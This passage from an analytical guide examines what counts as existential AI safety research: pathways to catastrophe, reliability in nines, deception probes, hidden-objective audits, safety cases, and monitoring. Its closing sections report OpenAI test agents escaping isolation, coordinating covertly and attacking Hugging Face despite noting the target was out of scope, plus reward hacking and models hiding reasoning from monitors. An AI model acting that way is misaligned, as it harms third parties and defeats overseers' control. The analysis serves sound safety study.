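Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The disruptions are harms that people usually class as social or ethical, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the displacement of workers. They can reinforce each other. For instance, disinformation might reduce trust in institutions, and those institutions might then cope badly with a cyberattack they could once have handled.

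Kasirzadeh contrasts her view with Ord's statement that an existential catastrophe is a "single decisive event". But Ord's definition also allows a slow decline with a point of no return, so the two disagree more about how a catastrophe is likely to happen than about what counts as one. A reviewer will find it harder to judge when the small harms add up to something existential. Kasirzadeh says that they must pass critical thresholds, and that setting a threshold would involve risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and continual monitoring, but she leaves evaluating particular thresholds to other work. Without a threshold, almost any harm could contribute to collapse, and the pathway would exclude very little.

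*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that doesn't require a collapse. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in cultural life. If AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions will no longer depend on people and will have less reason to respond to what they want. The effects could also spread between institutions. For example, companies that no longer employ many people might use their wealth to influence governments that no longer need many taxpayers. All of this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power, and people could accept every step because it was cheaper or more convenient than the alternative.

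Critch and Krueger's type 2b anticipated the economic part of this argument. In their example, autonomous corporations spread from finance and manufacturing into mining and oil, until they can sustain an economy without people. Humanity would then have nothing to trade for clean air or food. Because Critch and Krueger were concerned with extinction, they added the Human Fragility Argument to explain why a machine economy would be deadly. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, treat a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe in itself.

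The routes to catastrophe that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe would look different while they were happening. If disruptions were accumulating, as Kasirzadeh describes, institutions would probably recover more slowly from each successive shock. If people were gradually losing influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy might still grow quickly and cope well with shocks while the share of income and decisions that depended on humans shrank. A project that measures resilience could therefore miss gradual disempowerment completely.

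### Automated AI research

At the other extreme, a sudden acceleration in AI progress could lead to a catastrophe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include two of the field's best-known researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

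The paper describes a loop in which AI systems take over more of AI research, acting as a larger and faster research staff, and then produce better AI systems. It concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of the company's research work under only light human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. These self-reported figures are evidence of automation at one company, but they don't show that the loop will sustain itself.

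Whether AI progress accelerates after AI research is fully automated depends partly on the returns to research effort, or r. Each improvement takes more work than the last because new ideas get harder to find, but better AI also supplies more research labour. If r is below 1, the extra labour doesn't make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

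Chan and colleagues discuss several possible obstacles to a software-driven explosion, including limits on data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more. Computing power for experiments may matter most. The limited evidence suggests that an explosion could not happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed.

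Other analysts have quantified the same doubt. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that AI gradually takes over. AI has to become both capable of more tasks and cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. He drew the uncertain quantities at random many times, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the draws. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

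An intelligence explosion is not itself an existential catastrophe, so the pathway needs further steps. Chan and colleagues give three ways in which it could add to the danger:

- AI could create threats faster than society can adapt. It might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, for instance, but viruses spread by themselves and somebody has to manufacture and distribute vaccines.
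- People could lose the opportunity and the expertise to oversee AI research, and a misaligned system could then corrupt its successors or escape.
- A state or company with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one and override every check on its power.

These later steps have far less evidence than the loop does, and they have no probability estimates. A reviewer impressed by the estimates of r should note that they cover only the first half of the route.

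By contrast, the consequences for research are unusually concrete. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI performs, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would help economists estimate r. Much of this information exists only inside the companies.

### What "most probable" means

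The definition does not specify who decides which pathways are most probable, so in practice the reviewer decides, usually by relying on experts. Experts disagree, and their views vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people working at the leading AI companies. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), 14 of the 25 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk.

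A panel of academics could thus give a different answer from a panel of company researchers, and there are reasons to discount both. Company researchers can see unpublished results, but their employers benefit when people expect AI to become extremely powerful. Academics are more independent but may be looking at older systems. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the intelligence-explosion paper was written in a personal capacity, so readers shouldn't treat it as the position of OpenAI or Anthropic, though its writers still have connections to those companies. With only 25 interviews, a vote would be a poor way to settle the ranking in any case. It is better to ask why the experts disagree and whether the applicant has dealt with that reason.

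"Most probable" is also a comparison, so an author doesn't have to believe a catastrophe is likely. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand can still argue that most of that risk comes from automated research and very little from paperclip-style accidents.

The comparison depends on how people group the pathways. "AI systems seize power" must be more probable than "an AI system seizes power by manipulating a nuclear-armed government in the 2030s", because the first includes the second. A paper that describes one pathway in detail and the alternatives in general terms therefore makes the alternatives look more probable without justification. A reviewer should compare pathways at a similar level of detail, which is difficult with an idea as broad as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

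The hardest case to judge is research on a pathway that is unlikely but neglected. Suppose the best-known pathway has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and thousands of people work on it, while another has a 0.5% chance and nobody works on it. One more researcher might well reduce the total risk more by working on the neglected one. That is a good reason to fund her, but on a literal reading of part one her research doesn't count, because her pathway is not one of the most probable.

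The researcher could get around this in two ways. She could argue that existing problem lists are misguided because they leave out her pathway, since the Institute gives this kind of argument as an example of qualifying work. Or she could propose technical work under part two, which doesn't contain the words "most probable" and aims at an extremely low level of risk. Unlikely pathways matter more as that target gets stricter. Even if researchers eliminated the 5% pathway completely, the remaining 0.5% would still be a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe, which few people would call extremely low.

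### Analyses that fail

The most common fault is probably a missing step. Suppose an applicant argues that chatbots make people lonely, that lonely people have fewer children, and that humanity will therefore die out. The first two claims might be true, and a sociologist could usefully study them. But the applicant hasn't shown that birth rates would stay below replacement for centuries in every society on Earth, including those that reject chatbots, however hard people tried to raise them. Without that step, the argument doesn't establish an existential risk.

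Another fault is making a claim that no observation could test. Some people argue that a dangerous AI system would behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win. If so, good behaviour is little evidence of safety, since safe and dangerous systems would both show it, and bad behaviour would only confirm the danger. Critch and Krueger also take the possibility of hidden abilities seriously, but they conclude that researchers need a theory for recognising them. Researchers can fix an analysis of deception in the same way, by stating what would distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one. For example, a dangerous system might behave differently when it seems that nobody is watching, or researchers might find traces of the deception inside the model.

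Sceptics can make the same mistake. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the start of a feedback loop, while others see AI as an ordinary tool, comparable to spreadsheets or modern programming languages. If someone would call AI an ordinary tool no matter how much of the research it did, evidence about its share of the work could not change their view. Naam's essay is better in this respect, because better data from the companies would help to show whether his multiple of 5 to 10 is wrong.

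A claim can be hard to test now without being untestable. Nobody has yet measured whether experiments must grow with training runs, but the companies could find out, so the disagreement over computing power is a good subject for research. A reviewer should reject an analysis only if its author cannot describe any result that would change the conclusion.

### Turning a pathway into a measurement

The Institute's other example of part-one research involves a measurable property of AI systems that affects the chance of a catastrophe. The quantity r doesn't quite fit, because it describes a research process rather than an AI system. But in one step of the intelligence-explosion pathway, a misaligned AI system doing research could "poison" the development of its successors. The property would be how often a system working on its successor makes a change that nobody asked for and doesn't report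 it.

Evaluators could measure this by giving the system 1,000 tasks in an isolated copy of a company's research environment, such as cleaning training data or repairing the code that trains the next model. Reviewers would compare every change with the instructions and with the system's own account of its work. To estimate what share of unauthorised changes the reviewers miss, the evaluators could plant 100 of their own. If the reviewers caught 80 of those and also found 4 made by the system, the best estimate would be 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 hidden changes in 1,000 tasks, or 0.5%.

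Finding none would be only partly reassuring. With 1,000 tasks and reviewers who catch 80% of changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that gave its AI systems a million such tasks could have almost 4,000 hidden changes in its next model. Real tampering might also be harder to spot than planted changes, and a system might behave better if it could tell it was being tested.

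The proposal would still have to explain which changes matter. An unrequested change to a file's formatting has no bearing on extinction, but one that weakened monitoring or altered the successor's goals might. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recounts a related worry from one of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed. This researcher thought that the more concrete the "red lines" for automated research (limits that companies should not cross) became, the less they had to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. The same could happen here if evaluators counted every unreported edit because edits are easy to count. To avoid this, they could separately count the changes that would make the successor harder to oversee and use that number as the result.

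## Judging technical research meant to make the risk extremely low

Part two of the definition covers technical research that could help reduce the existential risk from AI to "extremely low levels", but the Future of Life Institute gives no number for "extremely low". A reviewer needs at least a rough number, because a project that could help cut the risk from 10% to 5% might be useless for cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01%.

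### Counting in nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, and Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply the same measure to existential risk. If p is the probability that things go well, the number of nines is

k = −log10(1 − p)

So 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. The scale also has values in between. For example, 95% is 1.3 nines.

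A count of nines means little without a time period. An existential risk of 0.1% a year amounts to three nines each year, but the chance of getting through a century at that rate is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, which is only one nine. To keep the risk for the whole century down to 0.1%, the annual risk would have to be about 0.001%.

Toby Ord's estimates in *The precipice* suggest one possible target. In 2020 he put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, and the risk from all natural causes together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000. These are one person's judgements, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If "extremely low" means no higher than the natural risk, the risk from AI would have to fall about a thousandfold, from one nine of safety (90%) to four (99.99%).

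| Existential risk over a century | Nines | Equivalent steady annual risk | Reduction from Ord's estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord's 2020 estimate for AI) | 1 | about 0.1% | none |
| 1% | 2 | about 0.01% | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 3 | about 0.001% | 100 times |
| 0.01% (Ord's 2020 estimate for all natural risks) | 4 | about 0.0001% | 1,000 times |

The natural level is an appealing target because humans have lived with it for about 300,000 years, but not everyone would call it extremely low. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

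Hendrycks and Mazeika would not stop reducing risk at four nines or any other number. They argue that in most industries the remaining risk eventually becomes acceptable, but that nobody can recover from even one existential catastrophe. They add that if catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average, so the returns don't diminish steeply.

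That last claim holds only if AI is the main danger. Suppose the other existential risks add up to 5% a century. Cutting AI risk from 10% to 1% then lowers the total from 15% to 6%, and civilisation's expected lifetime rises from about 7 centuries to 17. A second cut, from 1% to 0.1%, raises it only to about 20. A reviewer who accepts that other risks matter therefore has good reason to value the first cut far more than the second.

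### A million operations

A technique that people use very often has to be extraordinarily reliable each time. In the 2020 essay that rated research areas, Critch imagines that people carry out some operation involving AI a million times, which he calls a modest number given the world's population. The operation might be setting an AI agent to work on a long task. To be just 55% sure that none of the million will lead to a catastrophe such as extinction, people need a confidence in each one of

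0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994

or 99.99994% on average. That is about 6.2 nines per operation for a result only slightly better than a coin toss. To be 99.9% sure of the whole million, they would need nine nines per operation.

The calculation multiplies a million probabilities, which need not be equal. Each is the probability that an operation goes well given that all the earlier ones did. If a million copies of one model either all have a fatal flaw or all lack it, nearly all the doubt concerns the first copy, and someone who is 55% sure that the first copy lacks the flaw can be almost 55% sure that they all lack it. But the copies will work in different circumstances, which will change over time. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times because it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting.

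Testing alone cannot show that a risk is extremely low. A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.00006%, as Critch's example requires, testers would need about five million trials without a failure, more than the million operations that the trials were supposed to justify. They also couldn't let the failure happen, so they would have to test for a harmless warning sign and hope that it predicts the failure. A claim that the risk is extremely low therefore needs an explanation of why the system is safe as well as a record of good behaviour.

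### Success, adoption and effect

Part two covers research that "could, if successful, assist" humanity, and on a loose reading that includes almost everything. A better spam filter would save safety researchers a few minutes a day, so in some sense it would assist. A reviewer can exclude it by separating three quantities and multiplying them:

chance of success × chance of adoption if it succeeds × share of the risk removed if people adopt it

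The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the calculation works.

| Project | Success | Adoption | Share of AI risk removed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provably safe design for AI systems | 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.09% |
| A tool that detects deception inside a model | 20% | 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Cheaper monitoring of AI agents | 80% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.36% |

On these figures, the monitoring project is the best bet. If the total risk from AI is 10%, it removes about 0.04 percentage points. But it would contribute very little to making the risk extremely low. Gaining a single nine would take about 460 improvements of 0.5% each, even if their effects combined perfectly. The provably safe design would gain a nine by itself. If the design's chance of adoption rose from 10% to 50%, its product would be 0.45% and it would become the best bet as well.

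The words "if successful" let the reviewer assume that a project will succeed when deciding whether it counts. The reviewer can't also assume that its method will be adopted, since a method that works but isn't used removes no risk. A project that is unlikely to succeed can therefore count as existential safety research if there is a believable way for its results to be used. The spam filter doesn't count because its effect on the risk is negligible. The chance of success still matters when choosing which qualifying projects to fund, as does any gain in general capabilities that a project brings as a side effect.

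Whether developers adopt a safety measure depends a good deal on its cost. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A project that halved this overhead without making the monitoring less effective might do more good than one that made it slightly more effective but doubled the overhead. Competition also affects adoption. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) the company cites the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for standards that would apply to every developer.

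Adoption by one company is also not enough, because part two is about the risk from highly impactful AI in general. If ten companies each ran systems with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over a century, the combined risk would be 9.6%. If one of them made its systems perfectly safe, the combined risk would fall only to 8.6%.

Asking what share of the risk a project addresses might seem unfair to indirect work. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to any rule that researchers must link their work to one particular failure. They argue that accidents in complex systems usually have several interacting causes, and that such a rule would exclude work on things like safety culture, the cost of safety features, or operators who ignore warnings because there are too many. Their x-risk sheet, a form on which researchers explain how their work bears on existential risk, leaves room for such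 work. The objection is sound, but it does not justify counting the spam filter as existential safety research. Someone who improves alarms can say which step in running a dangerous system would go better and why that matters, even if nobody knows which disaster the alarms will prevent.

### Interpretability as a test case

Under the "to the extent that" condition, an interpretability project's explanation of what a model is doing now must help to predict the model's behaviour in new circumstances. That behaviour must also matter for a catastrophe.

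Research on deception comes closest to meeting both demands. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used artificial examples to train simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise deception from the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model. They then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety test. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary chat caused a false alarm.

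The "to the extent that" condition concerns the move from artificial examples to realistic scenarios, so this is a better candidate than research on how a network recognises curves. But a detection rate of 95% to 99% is only 1.3 to 2 nines. And if 10 responses in a million were deceptive, the probes would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance too weak for a robust defence.

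Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested interpretability in a different way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting mistakes in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the goal then tried to discover it, and three succeeded. The team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor the training data, which contained strong clues. The experiment therefore supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability.

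Researchers disagree about how reliable these methods can become. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that the tools are too imperfect for a clean result to show that a model is not deceptive. He still thought them worth having as one safeguard among several. The two positions are closer than they look, because a tool that finds "most" problems might catch less than 90% of them, which is less than one nine of reliability. If extremely low risk means four nines, other safeguards would have to provide most of the reliability even if Amodei's goal were fully met.

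Companies already use some of these methods. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a language model writes. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false. An applicant who improves a classifier like this can name a developer that would probably use it, which most interpretability researchers could not have done a few years ago.

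Such tools may become more important if models reveal less of their reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, which people or other AI systems can read for signs of trouble. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's model Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, monitors that read only the text will miss more, and monitors that read internal activity will have to catch what they miss.

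Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, tied with accountability for the highest score he gave any field, though he called his scores entirely subjective. His reasons differ somewhat from the Institute's. He values interpretability partly because it shows that public demands for understandable AI are realistic, and a tool could do this without predicting any catastrophe. Such a tool would fail the Institute's condition for interpretability but might still satisfy part two's opening sentence, because the fields listed there are only examples.

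An applicant could make a strong case by studying a model's internals, writing down how the model will behave in a few hundred situations that nobody has tried, and only then testing it. If these predictions were no better than those of someone who had seen only the model's past behaviour, the method would have little claim to meet this condition, even if it produced interesting pictures of the network's internals.

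### Proof and its limits

Some researchers want to replace tests of behaviour with mathematical proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a programme that would give AI systems safety guarantees with numbers attached. It combines:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable;
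- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to changes in supply and demand. The specification might be that the chance of a national blackout in any year stays below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the system's control strategy meets this limit. An engineer would not need to understand how the AI system found the strategy, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one.

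This programme fits part two's wording better than almost any other, because it aims for very low risk and could in principle quantify that risk. It also falls under two of the Institute's examples, verification and formalisms. Its weakness is that the proof applies only to its world model. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, such as an attacker who bribes an operator, and the omission would be fatal, the overall guarantee cannot exceed two nines, even if the proof itself has ten.

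It is hard to describe a power grid in this way, and far harder to describe everything a general-purpose assistant might affect. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers persuasion, politics and biology. Supporters can reply that AI may help write the models, and that society could get much of the benefit from systems that do narrower jobs under a guarantee. Adoption would then be the difficult step, because companies would have to choose the narrower systems over general ones their competitors were already selling.

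### Several imperfect safeguards

AI companies mostly rely on defence in depth, layering several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. OpenAI combines alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, with monitoring to detect them and security measures to limit what a model can reach.

Nines of reliability add up if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous actions. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, so three safeguards with one nine each make a system with three. Now suppose that in 1% of cases a single cause defeats all three, for example because the model has worked out how the company detects misbehaviour. The combined failure rate rises to about 1.1%, which leaves the system with about two nines. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. A project that finds and removes the common cause could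 be worth more than one that improves any single safeguard.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that the worry about unexpected failures is realistic. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests before restoring some access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) draws the lesson that the company should not depend on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now cuts its training systems off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also admits that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

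### Safety cases and the meaning of "low"

With several safeguards in place, somebody has to judge whether they are enough. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For AI, the argument changes as systems improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of weaker systems could argue that the systems are incapable of catastrophic harm. Once systems are capable of it, developers would have to show that safeguards work or that a system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

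OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 for building towards safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling them an "aspirational north star" and doubting that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, not a model's use inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

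The guidelines ask staff to record dissenting views and require senior leaders to approve a training run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but still not an adequate safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He worries about arguments that list the known risks and address them one by one, because the list may be incomplete. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. That is sensible if the aim is to make the risk extremely low, since a blocked attempt shows that one layer has failed.

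Anthropic publishes a similar argument and states the result in words. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low but not negligible". On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the rating to "low" for catastrophic harm from misalignment, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating.

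Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on which the later ratings rest, argues that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that if it existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. A reader can't tell from these words how many nines the company is claiming. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, this part of the risk is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%, or about two nines. If the phrases mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%, or nearly four nines. These percentages are invented, but both pairs are reasonable readings of the phrases.

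At 0.8%, the risk from this one source would be far above Ord's natural level, and a project to reduce it would clearly address part two. The reviewer might prefer a project on something else if the risk were 0.02%. The reviewer couldn't determine the level of existential risk from either figure, because catastrophic harm need not be existential and Anthropic's rating does not cover other developers' models.

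Outside review provides only limited assurance. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked their work. An argument of this kind needs reviewers who can check the evidence as well as the reasoning, because Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be better at hiding their actions than it believes.

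Asking for a number instead of a word would not necessarily help. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticised AI companies for setting quantitative risk thresholds without rigorous justification. A rough range with reasons, such as "between 0.05% and 1%, mainly because we may be missing covert behaviour", would be more useful than "low" or "0.37%", and would help identify the research most likely to narrow the range. Better methods for making and testing such estimates could qualify under part two, but filling in a safety case for one product is usually safety work, not research.

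### What "technical" leaves out

Part two covers only technical research, so a lawyer's design of a licensing system for AI developers can't qualify under it, even if licensing would reduce the risk more than any algorithm. The design probably wouldn't qualify under part one either, but a study of how unregulated competition leads companies to skip safety tests could.

This result is awkward because governance often determines how likely companies are to adopt a safe design, which is the second quantity in the calculation above. Raising that chance from 10% to 50% multiplies the design's value by five, as much as raising its chance of success from 1% to 5%. The omission reflects the scope of the Institute's technical fellowships, not a judgement that governance matters less. A funder who uses the definition for a broader purpose should either add a category for governance or accept that the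 money will go disproportionately to methods that no one is required to use.

Many proposals combine technical research with governance. In the November 2026 proposal that Anews describes, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going further. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested that common benchmarks could use perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Finding out whether perplexity indicates when monitoring will stop working is technical research and could qualify. Persuading rival companies and governments to accept the limits is governance.

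As Critch argued, technical work can make the political step easier by showing in advance that a requirement can be met. He warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even when doing so would help the cause. Reporting on monitorability may be an example of technical work helping in this way. Monitorability is how well monitors can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour. In 2025 a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report it, and The Next Web notes that under the European Union's code of practice, such a report becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

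A reviewer can judge a proposal that mixes technical and political work by asking whether the technical part would still be useful if the political part failed. Suppose a team wants to build a device that shows how much computing power a data centre is using, and also to draft a treaty that requires the device. Without the treaty, the device could still be useful to a single government or to companies that want to check on each other. The technical part would then have its own case for counting under part two. If the device would be useless without the treaty, that case depends on how likely the treaty is, and the applicants should estimate that likelihood and defend their estimate.

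## When work on present-day harms qualifies

Most AI safety work deals with harms that AI systems cause now or will probably cause soon, such as a car crash or an unfair court decision. Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, this work counts as existential safety research only if it is part of a coherent plan to generalise it and apply it to existential risk. The same condition applies to work that makes AI more competent in general.

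### What the plan must show

The Future of Life Institute doesn't spell out what makes a plan coherent. Its two verbs, "generalizing" and "applying", suggest that the applicant has to defend three claims:

- the failure behind today's harm would also occur in far more capable systems, where it could contribute to an existential catastrophe;
- the remedy would still work on those systems;
- someone could apply the remedy in time, and would have a reason to.

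A failure can reappear in stronger systems even if the remedy for it no longer works. About ten years ago, OpenAI had an AI agent play a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing the race. This is called reward hacking, which means that a system finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the boat as an early example of the behaviour that drove the company's agents to attack Hugging Face in July. Anyone who predicted at the time that the boat's fault would reappear in much stronger systems was right, but moving the targets would have fixed only that game. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still get through as tasks and models become more complex. A coherent plan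 would have needed a remedy for reward hacking in general.

A remedy that works can also come too late. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to a security test in which agents were using shared software as a message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. An applicant who proposes a better warning system should therefore explain who would receive its warnings and what would make them act.

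### ARCHES on present and future systems

In their 2020 report ARCHES, Critch and Krueger make three statements about how the problems of present-day AI relate to existential safety:

1. Deployments of present-day AI pose no existential risk, because the systems are too limited in what they can do and where people use them.
2. Present-day AI does pose safety problems, and solutions that generalise well to more powerful systems could improve existential safety.
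3. Present-day AI also raises problems that people don't usually class as safety, such as fairness and accountability. These could become matters of existential safety once AI has much more influence on the world, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public.

If the opening statement is true, work that makes today's systems safer reduces existential risk only if it generalises beyond those systems. The other two statements describe how work on collision avoidance and fairness, respectively, might generalise.

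Critch and Krueger say that some methods give "a false sense of security" because they stop working on more powerful systems. Their example is the rule that you turn off a machine when it malfunctions. This works for most machines, but it fails if a system is so involved in distributing food that no government would dare to turn it off, or if the system can plan ways to stop people from doing so. A team that had relied on the off switch for years might not have prepared anything else.

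A method can also fail because the number of systems grows, even if no single system becomes more capable. Critch and Krueger imagine a breakthrough in getting one AI system to serve one person, which leads companies to release many such systems before anyone has studied how they will interact. A plan should therefore cover many systems acting at once as well as one very capable system.

### Whether today's systems are still too limited

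A reviewer in 2026 shouldn't simply accept the 2020 claim that present-day systems are too limited to be an existential danger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, provides the most detailed independent evidence. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

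Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents discovered previously unknown security flaws, divided up the work, and broke into another company's production systems. Some noted that the target was outside their assignment but carried on.

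Systems with these abilities are not "too limited" in any ordinary sense. What happened also supports the worry about numbers, since testing one agent in isolation would have missed most of it.

The incident was very far from an existential catastrophe. Critch and Krueger judge whether a technology is existentially dangerous by whether people could stop or reverse its effects, and in this case they could. OpenAI shut down the models, and its customers' data was unaffected. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake. The incident was caused mainly by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it doesn't strictly contradict a statement about deployments. But that distinction is only slightly reassuring, because ARCHES includes systems that get out by their own efforts.

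OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" and points out that the agents were running without the safeguards in its products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If it applied directly to the 700 attackers, 7 would remain, and a single agent was enough to start the main message board. The behaviour was also not new. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

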